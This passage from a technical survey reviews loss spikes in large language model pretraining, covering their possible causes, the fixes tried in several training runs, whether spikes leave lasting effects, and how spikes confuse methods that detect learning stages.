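The size of the sudden move follows from Adam's formula. Without the running averages, the update is the learning rate times g/(|g| + ε), where g is the gradient. With an ε of 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives an update of about 0.01 times the learning rate, and a gradient of 10⁻⁷ gives about 0.91 times the learning rate. The update grows about 92-fold even though both gradients are tiny.

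Measurements from the 546B model support the early steps of this explanation. Four layers had gradients well below 10⁻⁸, and before a spike, gradients in the early layers grew one training step before the loss did. Adam's updates formed a bell curve around zero in layers that were training normally, but in the layers with tiny gradients, the ratio of Adam's two averages clustered near +0.92 and −0.92, as expected if gradients were nearly constant.

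The argument that such updates must lead to divergence is less convincing because it assumes that a random vector with many entries is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs. This is true only if a few entries are far larger than the rest. If the entries are normally distributed, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is about 0.8, regardless of the number of entries. The calculation also treats the Hessian as the square of a random matrix, which may not describe a real network.

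The theory also cannot explain why some spikes recover and others do not. Molybog and colleagues found similar distributions of updates at the start of one spike and after the loss had recovered from another. They blame Adam because every large run had used it, but acknowledge that they would need a comparison with another optimizer to test this.

A sudden change in a layer with tiny gradients would explain why the ordinary gradient norm gives such poor warning of a spike. The norm combines gradients from the whole model, so even a thousandfold rise in such a layer may not be visible. In *K2-Horizon*, an elevated gradient norm was clearly associated with a spike only in the ten steps before it, when each standard deviation multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9. That rise may already have been part of the spike.

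The best support from the six cases is OLMo 2's smaller ε in Adam, which should keep more layers updating and did steady the gradient norm. Bai and colleagues instead removed a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 when the spike began. The two results are compatible because a large ε shrinks Adam's updates, which can stop an instability already under way but can leave layers barely updating over a long run.

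### Growing attention and output scores

Attention scores depend on the product of queries and keys, so doubling the weights that produce both makes the scores four times as large. As scores grow, each token's attention collapses onto a single other token. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this problem in small models by using high learning rates. They trained each model at seven peak rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and calculated its sensitivity to the learning rate:

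$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\min\left(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0\right) - \ell^*\right]$$

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the lowest final loss at any of the rates. A model that reaches the same final loss at every rate scores zero.

Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models diverged at lower learning rates without QK-norm, but that with it even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained to a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3. They also used the growth of attention scores in smaller models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. A training run confirmed the prediction, a test that few other explanations of instability have passed.

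However, Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and say that their results do not concern loss spikes. Some of Chen and colleagues' small models had fast spikes even with QK-norm, which shows that the two problems can be separate.

Marin 32B trained smoothly after the team added QK-norm, which is the best evidence that limiting attention scores can also stop spikes. But Olmo 3 still had gradient spikes with QK-norm, so attention scores cannot account for all of them. The findings on model size could also explain why Marin's 8B model was stable at more than twice the 32B's learning rate.

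The scores at the model's output can drift as well. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Across the vocabulary, these gradients add up to zero. With three tokens at probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the third one correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average score unchanged.

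Adam rescales each gradient separately, which breaks the balance between them. For example, if it made the gradients for three output scores the same size, the scores of the two incorrect tokens would fall and the score of the correct one would rise, so the average would drop. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, output scores became very negative late in training. Z-loss fixed this, as did weight decay in their larger models.

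Chen and colleagues traced the damage from this drift to rounding. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed this layer in bfloat16 failed first, followed by those that kept a 32-bit master copy of its weights. Models that also computed the layer in 32 bits remained stable with all five seeds.

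Three fixes each prevented the failures: adding z-loss, subtracting the average from the output weights after each step, and training the output layer with SGD with momentum. These fixes also helped against fast spikes in the team's other models. The experiments isolate a cause better than anything in the six large runs, but they used very small models at unusually high learning rates, and Marin 32B spiked despite using z-loss.

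### Small embeddings that produce large gradients

Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, showed why the usual normalization before each block can make gradients explode when embeddings are small. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation σ_x also multiplies the gradient passing back through the normalization by 1/σ_x. For a feed-forward block, the factor by which the gradient can grow is at most

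$$1 + \frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ffn}}}\right)^2$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the block's two weight matrices, d is the model's width, and d_ffn is the width inside the block.

In a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an inner width of 16,384, the small-weight formula BigScience first used for its 104B model gives the embeddings a standard deviation of about 0.01. With the usual extra reduction in each block's output matrix, the limit in the first layer is about 46. It would be about 1.4 if the embeddings had a standard deviation of 1.

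Takase and colleagues recommend keeping the weights inside the blocks small and the standard deviation of the embeddings close to 1. They enlarged the embeddings by multiplying them by √d, as the original Transformer did, or by adding a LayerNorm. In experiments with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, models that met both conditions avoided loss and gradient spikes. A standard 1.7B model spiked early and then diverged at about 13,000 steps.

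BLOOM met both conditions, with small initial weights and a LayerNorm after the embedding. OPT-175B also had small initial weights but lacked that LayerNorm, and it was unstable. The most direct support from a large project comes from OLMo 2, where removing weight decay from the embeddings kept them larger and reduced gradient spikes. But Ai2 also made the initial weights inside the blocks larger, contrary to the first condition, and spikes disappeared from its test run. The formula gives only an upper limit on gradient size, so initial weights can be larger than Takase and colleagues recommend without producing large gradients.

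GLM-130B, a bilingual model from Tsinghua University, used a different fix that reduces the gradient reaching the embeddings:

$$E \leftarrow \gamma E + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{detach}(E)$$

The detach operation makes the software treat its input as a constant when it computes gradients. The embeddings keep the same values, but with a γ of 0.1 their gradients shrink to a tenth of their original size.

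Adam's rescaling would cancel most of this reduction. The fix could still help by making embedding gradients a smaller part of the total norm that clipping limits, or by bringing them closer to ε. It does not make the embeddings larger, so it fails Takase and colleagues' second condition. They report that methods failing their conditions, including some that other teams had recommended, remained prone to gradient spikes.

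### Bad data as a trigger

Engineers often suspect that a loss spike was caused by the data the model was training on at the time. According to Molybog and colleagues, Google's PaLM team skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches after each rollback, and the spikes did not return. To test whether the data was the cause, the team later trained the model on the skipped batches and again saw no spikes. Molybog and colleagues mention dozens of spikes in PaLM's training, while *COPUS* mentions about 20.

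The replay shows that the text alone was not enough to cause a spike, but the text may still have contributed. A batch might be harmful only when the weights and the optimizer are in a particular state, as *Every FLOP Counts* concluded from the Ling training runs. Molybog and colleagues' theory also depends on both the batch and the state of training. Under that theory, skipping data would remove the rare batch that destabilizes a layer whose gradients have become very small, but leave the layer vulnerable to the next such batch.

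In small models, Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that had triggered spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but new spikes appeared a few steps later.

*K2-Horizon* contains an unplanned test of whether certain batches reliably cause spikes. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate. Including abandoned branches, the 3.7B had 226 spike episodes and the 36B had 33. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches and had 509 and 105 episodes, though the 7B's learning rate was twice as high. If certain batches reliably caused spikes, the counts within each pair should have been much closer. The K2 Team does not report how many spikes occurred at the same steps in both models in a pair, which would show how often particular text triggered them.

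The chemistry team also could not trace its spikes to particular data, and the spikes occurred with several shuffling orders. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes models trained on text together with biological sequences and structures, names occasional batches with large gradients as the most likely trigger, but this is an interpretation of the loss curves. Ai2's controlled experiment with repeated text is better evidence that data can trigger spikes, although the same sequences were harmless in some models and some data orders.

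### What the fixes in the six cases support

| Case | Change and result | Explanation it bears on | Tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Lower learning rate after a rollback; run recovered each time | Steps too large, but fits most others | No |
| OPT-175B | Stricter gradient clipping; helped early | Lagging second moment | No |
| OPT-175B | Reset loss scale; rescued some runs | FP16 overflow | No |
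| OPT-175B | Newer Megatron; less pressure on activations | Growing activations | No |
| 104B | Halved learning rate; still spiked | Steps too large | Before and after only |
| 104B | β₂ lowered to 0.95; no help | Against a lagging second moment | Before and after only |
| 104B, BLOOM | Smaller initial weights; 104B got past its first steps | Large attention scores | Before and after only |
| 104B, BLOOM | LayerNorm after the embedding; fewer lasting spikes | Small embeddings | Before and after only |
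| BLOOM | bfloat16; stable run | FP16 overflow | No |
| BLOOM | Cleaner data; stable run | Bad data | No |
| OLMo 2 | Repeated text excluded; fewer gradient spikes | Bad data as a trigger | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | Larger initial weights; far fewer spikes | Signals shrinking between layers | Yes, in a run designed to spike |
| OLMo 2 | Output normalization and QK-norm; fewer gradient spikes | Growing activations and attention scores | Scores only for the pair |
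| OLMo 2 | Z-loss; effect unknown | Drifting output scores | No |
| OLMo 2 | Smaller ε; steadier gradient norm | Quiet layers | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | No weight decay on embeddings; fewer gradient spikes | Small embeddings | Yes |
| K2-65B | Rollback; got past both spikes | Unlucky match of data and saved state | Unclear |
| Marin 32B | Clipped gradients and updates; still spiked | Against a lagging second moment | No |
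| Marin 32B | Muon in place of AdamW; still spiked | Against a lagging second moment | No, learning rate changed too |
| Marin 32B | QK-norm; spikes stopped | Growing attention scores | Nearly, but with a new warmup |
| PolyPythias | No fix tried | None | No |

Only Ai2 systematically tested fixes separately, and most of its results concern gradient spikes. No fix in the table has a controlled test on a full-size run with loss spikes. In the chemistry models, changing the numerical precision had no effect on the spikes, and more weight decay only delayed them. The team prevented the spikes by combining a low β₂ with normalization before each block, so either change alone might have been enough.

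### Recent runs reported without spikes

Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The model, which is unrelated to LLM360's K2 series, has about 1 trillion parameters. Its developers used Muon together with QK-clip, a method that limits attention scores by changing the weights. After each step, the software finds the largest score S_max in every attention head. If it exceeds a threshold τ, which was 100 for Kimi K2, the basic form of the method shrinks the head's query and key weights:

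$$W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\tfrac{\tau}{S_{\max}}}\;W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\tfrac{\tau}{S_{\max}}}\;W_K$$

If the largest score is 400, this halves both sets of weights, which lowers the score to 100. Heads below the threshold stay the same, whereas QK-norm changes every head throughout training.

In a smaller Moonshot model trained with Muon but without QK-clip, the largest attention scores passed 1,000. This shows that QK-clip addressed a real problem. But Moonshot did not train a full-size model without it, so nobody knows whether Kimi K2 would have spiked without QK-clip.

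Reports from 2026 make it harder to credit any single method for preventing spikes. Arcee's Trinity models had no loss spikes with Muon, and Marin's 2026 models trained smoothly with a mix of safeguards that included QK-norm and z-loss. These runs show that spikes are avoidable even over trillions of tokens, but not which safeguards are necessary. "No spikes" may also mean only that none were visible on a plot, in which case the K2 Team's sensitive rule might find some.

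Spikes still occur in new models. Chen and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, among the large runs with documented instabilities, and all six K2-Horizon models had spikes. Four of the six used a new safeguard called grouped RMSNorm, which divides each vector of width d into k groups and normalizes each group separately. No entry can then exceed √(d/k) before any learned scaling. For the 32B model, with a width of 5,120 and four groups, this lowers the limit from about 72 to about 36.

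The K2 Team writes that grouping substantially improved stability, but gives no spike counts for the same model with and without it. The largest model used ordinary RMSNorm and needed the most rollbacks for the length of its run. But the 0.9B model also used ordinary RMSNorm and was stable, while the 7B model had four groups and more spike episodes than any other model.

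## Do spikes leave lasting effects?

Even the newest training recipes do not prevent every spike, so it matters how spikes affect the model. A spike can have four kinds of lasting effect, and each requires a different comparison to detect.

- The loss stays higher. To detect this, researchers need the loss on the same held-out text from a branch that did not spike, at the same step and learning rate.
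- Benchmark scores end lower. This also takes a matching branch, plus a second normal branch to show how much scores differ by chance.
- The internal representations (how the network encodes information) or circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) differ. Normal branches drift apart internally too, so the spiked branch must differ from a normal one by more than two normal ones differ from each other.
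- The run becomes more prone to further spikes. Testing this means counting later spikes on several branches with and without an initial spike.

### Why a recovered loss is not enough

A branch that returns to its pre-spike loss is still behind, because a branch without the spike would have improved in the meantime. Late in training, the gap can be too small to see. In the second phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the average loss fell by about 0.03 nats over roughly 190,000 steps. At that pace, losing 10,000 steps of progress, or 336 billion tokens, would raise the loss by about 0.0016 nats, much less than the typical single-step fluctuation of about 0.012 nats in the first phase.

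The loss also averages over all kinds of text, so it can hide changes in particular skills. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked Pythia 160M's accuracy on a task in which a sentence names two people and repeats one name, and the model must supply the other. Accuracy fell below chance and later recovered, while the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000.

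Models that perform equally well can also differ internally. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens using crosscoders, which find features (recurring patterns in the activations) across several checkpoints at once. It measured how much each feature affected the model's answers at each checkpoint. The last two checkpoints performed about equally well and shared most of their important features, but each had many important features of its own. These differences arose without a spike, so finding new features after a spike would not show that the spike caused them.

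Two models can even make identical predictions and still differ in how likely they are to fail later. Suppose E is the matrix that produces the output scores and μ is the average of its rows. Subtracting μ from every row gives a new matrix E′. This shifts all the scores for a token equally, so the predicted probabilities p stay the same. With y as the correct answer and V as the vocabulary size, the gradient passed back to the rest of the network is also unchanged:

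$$E'^\top(p-y) = E^\top(p-y) - \mu\sum_{i=1}^{V}(p_i-y_i) = E^\top(p-y)$$

The last sum is zero because the entries of p and y each add up to one. Without weight decay, a large μ therefore matters only through rounding error. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of error before their slow divergences. Even if the loss is normal after a spike, the model may still be vulnerable to it.

### What the six cases record

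The table lists BigScience's failed 104B model separately from BLOOM.

| Run | Recovery time | Loss afterwards | Later instability | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | rolled back after divergences | unknown | repeated divergences | none |
| BigScience 104B | about 2,000 steps, if at all | back to old level in some branches | usually failed again after a rollback | none |
| BLOOM-176B | about 200 steps | no lasting rise reported | none reported | none |
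| OLMo-0424 7B | no figure published | no figure published | spikes became more frequent | none at full length |
| K2-65B | unclear; spikes lasted about 34 and 8 checkpoints | no figure published | second spike after the first rollback | normal checkpoints with matching numbers |
| Marin 32B | quick until step 80,000; the spike there did not recover | higher | team could no longer avoid spikes | QK-norm branch, with a different architecture |
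| PolyPythias 410M, seeds 3 and 4 | no figure published | no figure published; final accuracy low | no figure published | eight stable seeds, with other weights and data order |

Instability that follows a spike can have a separate cause. A rollback resumes training from a checkpoint saved before the spike, so K2-65B's second spike occurred on a branch that had never been through the first. The same is true of OPT-175B's later divergences. In both runs, the causes of the later instability must have been present at the restart or arisen afterwards. OLMo-0424 is a more likely case of spikes doing cumulative damage, but its slowly growing gradients could explain the increase in spikes equally well.

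### Harmless interruptions

Four K2-Horizon models provide indirect evidence that the spikes engineers leave alone do little harm. The models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, but their final histories contain 403 spike episodes for the 7B, 225 for the 3.7B, 100 for the 32B and 30 for the 36B. The K2 Team divided each model's loss curve by its loss at the end of training, and the four curves nearly coincided. If spikes halfway through had permanently raised the 7B's loss by 2%, the first half of its curve would have been about 2% below the others.

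This comparison cannot rule out damage from very early spikes, because dividing by the final loss would remove most of any lasting increase in loss that began near the start of training. The comparison also gives little information about particular skills.

The final histories also leave out many of the worst spikes. *K2-Horizon* describes one in the largest model that began at step 84,114, raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4, and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The loss was still elevated when the branch ended 433 steps after the spike began. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the new branch did not spike over the same steps.

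Comparing these two branches would have been useful, but the team usually kept only one checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The spiked branch ended at step 84,547, before the next checkpoint was due, so outsiders probably have no weights from it to study.

### Lasting damage

The developers of K2-65B, K2-V2 and Ling all report that long spikes can hurt a model's performance, but none of their reports gives benchmark scores for matched checkpoints. *Every FLOP Counts* also does not make clear whether Ling's scores recovered after wide spikes. A model tested during a spike would probably score badly even if the damage were temporary. The paper illustrates the benefit of skipping and retrying data with two training loss curves, which cannot show whether the damage to performance lasts.

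The two PolyPythias outliers are stronger evidence of lasting effects because their accuracy stayed low until the end of training and can be compared with that of eight normal seeds. But the outliers' weights began to change unusually before their test scores fell, so the spikes may not have caused the damage.

The same problem affects the evidence from slow divergences. Chen and colleagues trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens each, about 240 tokens per parameter, which is roughly 12 times the compute-optimal amount under the Chinchilla scaling rule. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training. The run with the higher rate then stopped improving, and its loss on evaluation text rose steadily and did not recover. However, the growing scores in the output layer were already a problem before the loss rose.

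Chen and colleagues' five pairs of models, with and without learned normalization gains, are the closest thing to a comparison of language models with and without fast spikes. In their example pair, with 162 million parameters, the model with gains had no fast spikes and none of the other model's large swings in output scores. However, the gains also change what the network can compute and how it learns, so a difference in final quality could come from the gains rather than the absence of spikes.

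No published study appears to have compared the final quality, representations or circuits of a language model with and without a spike while keeping everything else the same.

*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) studied speech language models during fine-tuning. Three of them collapsed within the first ten steps and then began to recover. The study used layer patching, which combines the computation of two versions of a model at a chosen layer, to test how compatible each checkpoint was with the original model. Compatibility was generally worse near the peak of the collapse than at step 10. The most affected layers varied between models and steps.

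This suggests that recovery can reorganize computation across much of the network. But fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so some of the mismatch with the original would have appeared even without a collapse. Applying the same method to the K2-65B checkpoint pairs would be a better test of spikes in pretraining.

### Catapults

A rise in loss can also move a network to a better region. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, described a process they called the catapult mechanism, beginning with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two lists of n weights, u and v, and a single training example. Its output is f = v·u/√n, the correct output is zero, and the loss is f²/2. A measure of the loss's curvature is

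$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2}{n}$$

With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent turns the output f into f′ and the curvature λ into λ′:

$$\frac{f'}{f} = 1-\eta\lambda+\frac{(\eta f)^2}{n}$$

$$\lambda-\lambda' = (4-\eta\lambda)\,\frac{\eta f^2}{n}$$

For a wide network, the result depends on the learning rate and the initial curvature λ₀:

1. If η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks towards zero and the curvature barely changes.
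2. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows at first. Once f² is comparable to n, the second equation reduces the curvature substantially. When the curvature has fallen below 2/η, the loss can converge.
3. If η is above 4/λ₀, the output and the curvature both grow, and training diverges.

For example, with n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, η = 1.5 and an initial output of 1, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps, then falls below its starting value by step 11. The curvature ends at about 0.12, far below the stability limit of 1.33.

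Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same behaviour in practical image classifiers, including a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet trained on photographs. The loss rose for fewer than ten steps, and the curvature fell as predicted. ReLU networks could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, rather than 4/λ₀.

When models trained for the same number of steps, the best test accuracy came from learning rates high enough to cause a catapult. Higher rates also move the weights further in the same number of steps, so the experimenters repeated the comparison with the product of learning rate and training steps held constant. After a final period at a low rate, the Wide ResNets trained at catapult rates were still the most accurate. A smaller convolutional network did equally well across a wide range of rates, and its accuracy showed no relationship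 with curvature.

These experiments compare different learning rates, so they do not isolate the effect of the rise in loss. A high learning rate could improve the result in other ways. The networks also used squared error and plain SGD, whereas language models generally use cross-entropy and AdamW. Lewkowycz and colleagues expected similar behaviour with cross-entropy but did not test it.

Later experiments linked catapults to ordinary loss spikes during SGD training and to better feature learning. They measured what a network had learned with the average gradient outer product:

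$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

Here the gradients are with respect to the input, so G shows which changes to the input affect the output most. If the correct answer depends on only two of a hundred input values and the network has learned the right features, G will be concentrated on those two. Smaller batches produced more catapults, brought G closer to that of the true function, and improved test performance. But smaller batches also make the training gradients noisier, which could help even without spikes.

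### Slingshots and delayed generalization

*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) connected late spikes with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters to divide numbers modulo a prime. It reached high accuracy on the training examples by about step 300, but didn't begin to improve on new examples until after step 100,000.

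Without weight decay, Adam repeatedly took the network through a cycle:

1. After the network had learned the training examples, the weights in its last layer grew quickly while the features in earlier layers barely changed.
2. The training loss spiked, and the curvature in the direction of the update briefly peaked.
3. The last layer stopped growing, and the earlier features changed rapidly.
4. Accuracy on new examples often improved before the cycle began again.

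To test the connection, Thilak and colleagues varied ε, the constant in Adam's divisor. Smaller values produced more cycles and earlier grokking. At 10⁻⁵, the cycles disappeared, and the network had not learned to solve new examples after 500,000 steps. They explained this with a simplified version of Adam, without running averages, on a quadratic loss. This version is certain to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η. At their learning rate, η = 0.001, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ raises this limit from 0.00002 to 0.02.

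However, raising ε also shrinks the network's updates when its gradients are tiny, as they are once it has memorized the training examples. For a gradient of 10⁻⁸, the simplified update is about 500 times smaller with an ε of 10⁻⁵ than with 10⁻⁸. The network may have failed to generalize because it had nearly stopped learning.

Other experiments by Thilak and colleagues show that the spikes were not necessary for generalization. With well-chosen weight decay, the same transformer generalized about as well and much sooner, without becoming unstable. Normalizing the last layer's weights and inputs gave similar results without the spikes. The cycle may therefore have helped because it stopped the last layer's weights from growing.

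The evidence from image classification is weaker. A 12-layer vision transformer usually reached its best test accuracy after the cycles began, but with some combinations of learning rate and dataset size it did better before them. The cycles also appeared in small convolutional and fully connected networks trained with Adam. The experimenters did not find them with SGD or Adagrad.

These studies provide little evidence about whether spikes help large language models. Grokking happens when a network has memorized a small dataset but still predicts new examples poorly. In most pretraining runs, the model sees much of its text only once, so the training loss mostly measures how well it predicts new text. K2-65B also has about 144,000 times as many parameters as the grokking transformer and trained with weight decay from the start.

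Shallow networks may also not show the instability that matters in large ones. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, spikes did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers and appeared more likely as depth increased. If spikes were useful in language-model pretraining, a branch that spiked should eventually outperform a matching branch that did not, but none of the six cases reports this.

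### Faults that come before the spike

Measurements taken before spikes support the view that many spikes are symptoms of an earlier problem. In the 10-million-parameter language model studied by Bai and colleagues, Adam's second-moment estimate for the embeddings and some attention weights shrank before each of seven spikes. It was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. At that rate, the estimate would lose 63% of its size in 1,000 steps. In their 187-million-parameter model, gradients in some layers also shrank before a spike between steps 14,250 and 14,400.

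The K2-Horizon replays are stronger evidence because the team trained through the same steps from different saved states. Of the six replays from the original checkpoint at step 199,500 that got far enough, five spiked. After the deeper rollback, all four restarts from step 199,500, presumably using the new branch's checkpoint, got through without a spike. If both checkpoints were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

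But an existing fault does not always keep causing spikes. BLOOM's engineers report one spike and no later instability. This may be because a spike can correct the condition that caused it. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a spike restored Adam's shrunken second-moment estimate. In a catapult, the rise in loss lowers the curvature. A spike could therefore correct the problem that caused it and still damage something the model had learned.

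Researchers could test whether a spike affects later stability by starting several pairs of branches shortly before one. In each pair, one branch would continue normally, while the other would use a lower learning rate for a few hundred steps to avoid the spike. Both would then train with the same settings. If the spiked branches had more spikes later than the others, the first spike had probably made them less stable; if they had fewer, it had probably corrected a problem. Similar numbers would suggest that the spike had changed little and that any remaining weakness had been there before. The temporary change in learning rate could also affect stability, so researchers would have to try the same change when no spike was approaching.

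## How stage detectors should treat spikes

Spikes complicate research on how language models learn, even when they do no lasting harm. A stage detector is any method that infers boundaries between phases of learning from losses, weights, representations or behavior. Such methods look for abrupt changes, so a spike, or a learning-rate cut that engineers make in response to one, can look like a boundary.

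The formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, is the standard example of a transition worth finding. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the latest token is "Ada", an induction head finds the earlier mention and makes "Lovelace" more likely. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks how these heads formed in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common longer phrases. Heads that attend to the previous token then strengthened, induction heads began to form at step 8,500, and the model began to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Attention patterns and predictions changed together, and training with five seeds gave the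 same first four stages.

A real transition can be as brief as a spike. Van der Wal and colleagues report that induction heads form in Pythia at about step 1,000, and the nearest saved checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss a change just because it spans only one or two checkpoints.

### Change points in the loss

Change-point methods divide a series into segments, each with its own average level. A common version chooses the segments that minimize

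$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\left[\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\gamma(y_i-\theta)+P\right]$$

Here θ is the segment's level, γ is the penalty for a value's distance from that level, usually the squared distance, and P is a penalty that discourages extra segments. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) proves that with this γ, or any other that grows without limit, one sufficiently extreme value always gets a segment of its own. The method then reports two false change points, one on each side of that value.

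If a loss series has 143,000 steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and P is twice the natural logarithm of the number of steps, then P is about 24. Two extra change points add about 48 to the penalty, so a single step gets its own segment if it is more than about 7 standard deviations above its segment's level. The one-step spike in *K2-Horizon* that scored about 15 on the K2 Team's scale would easily exceed this threshold.

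Fearnhead and Rigaill handle spikes by capping the cost of each value. With a cap at 3 standard deviations, the maximum cost per step is 9, so a spike of five steps or fewer creates no boundary, however high it goes. A spike that stays near one height for six steps or more still creates a boundary. Ignoring 200-step spikes would require a penalty of about 900, which would also hide real changes. For two stages of 20,000 steps each, the smallest detectable difference in level would rise from about 0.05 to 0.3 standard deviations.

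Some detectors look for a change of slope. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how masked language models acquire syntax, defines a breakthrough in a metric f as the step t that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

where Δ is a chosen interval. If accuracy is flat and then starts rising by 5 points per interval, the formula gives 5 at the start of the rise. A dip of 3 points at a single checkpoint gives 6, because the fall and the recovery both count. The detector would pick the dip over the real breakthrough.

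Even without spikes, the choice of method can move a stage boundary by thousands of steps. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 categories of English grammar to find the checkpoint at which it began to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For nine categories in which the correct preference emerged late, one method placed the change at step 20,367 on average, and another at step 6,994. The method that gave the later estimates compares the average before each candidate step with the average after it, and weights the two equally however few checkpoints they contain. A spike at one of the last few checkpoints could therefore shift the result considerably.

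No published study appears to have run these detectors on a language model's loss with and without a known spike.

### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues found their stages with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a minimum. The nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. For a model with two weights, the LLC is 1 if the loss is w₁² + w₂², 3/4 if the loss is w₁² + w₂⁴, which is flatter near zero, and 1/2 if the second weight has no effect.

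Researchers estimate the LLC at a checkpoint w* by sampling weights around it:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\right)$$

The expectation is the average loss of the sampled weights. The factor nβ sets the scale, and Hoogland and colleagues used about 21.7 for their language model. They smoothed the resulting curve and placed stage boundaries where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, and how close to zero the slope must be.

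The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and mid-training checkpoints are usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the checkpoint. They call the lack of a theory for this an open problem. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the estimator with the same caveat.

The LLC is much harder to estimate at a checkpoint inside a spike, because many nearby weights may have a lower loss. If the samples' loss averaged 1 nat below the checkpoint's, the estimate would be −21.7, although a true LLC is always positive. A negative estimate would be an obvious warning, but a smaller error could leave the estimate positive and too low. On a rising curve, one low estimate creates a peak just before the spike and a trough at the spike, which adds two false boundaries unless the smoothing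 removes them. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) discusses placing boundaries at every peak and trough, a rule with the same weakness, but its own boundaries were chosen partly by eye.

Nobody appears to have measured the local learning coefficient (LLC) through a loss spike. Any such test would have to allow for stage boundaries shifting for reasons other than the spike. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), estimating the LLC on different text moved one stage from steps 6,500–8,500 to steps 5,500–8,000.

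### Representations and behavior

Representation shift measures how much a model's internal encoding changes from one checkpoint to the next. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each PolyPythias checkpoint, then measured the angle between the classifiers from consecutive checkpoints. An angle of 0° means no change, and 90° is the maximum.

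If checkpoint B falls inside a spike, the shifts from the previous checkpoint A to B and from B to the next checkpoint C will probably both be large. Comparing A directly with C helps distinguish a temporary disturbance from a real transition. A and C should differ about as much as two checkpoints that far apart usually do if the disturbance was temporary, and more if there was a real transition.

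*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* reports a related measurement of its chemistry models, but of weights rather than representations. It tracks a statistic of the weight matrices, λ_max, across a spike from which the loss did not recover. Immediately after the spike, the variance of λ_max collapsed in the feed-forward layers but stayed about the same for the queries, keys and values. A detector that used only attention weights might therefore miss a spike that was obvious in the feed-forward weights.

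Representations can also change without any new ability. *Crosscoding Through Time* compares activations between checkpoints and uses grammar tests. In Pythia 1B, activations and grammar accuracy both changed sharply between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with accuracy rising from about 50% to over 90%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

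A spike would appear in behavioral tests as a sudden loss of ability, like the near-random scores in *Every FLOP Counts*. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts statistical methods from physics to find abrupt changes in a model's outputs, including during Pythia's training. These methods need little prior knowledge of what the change will look like, so they could also detect a spike that affected the outputs.

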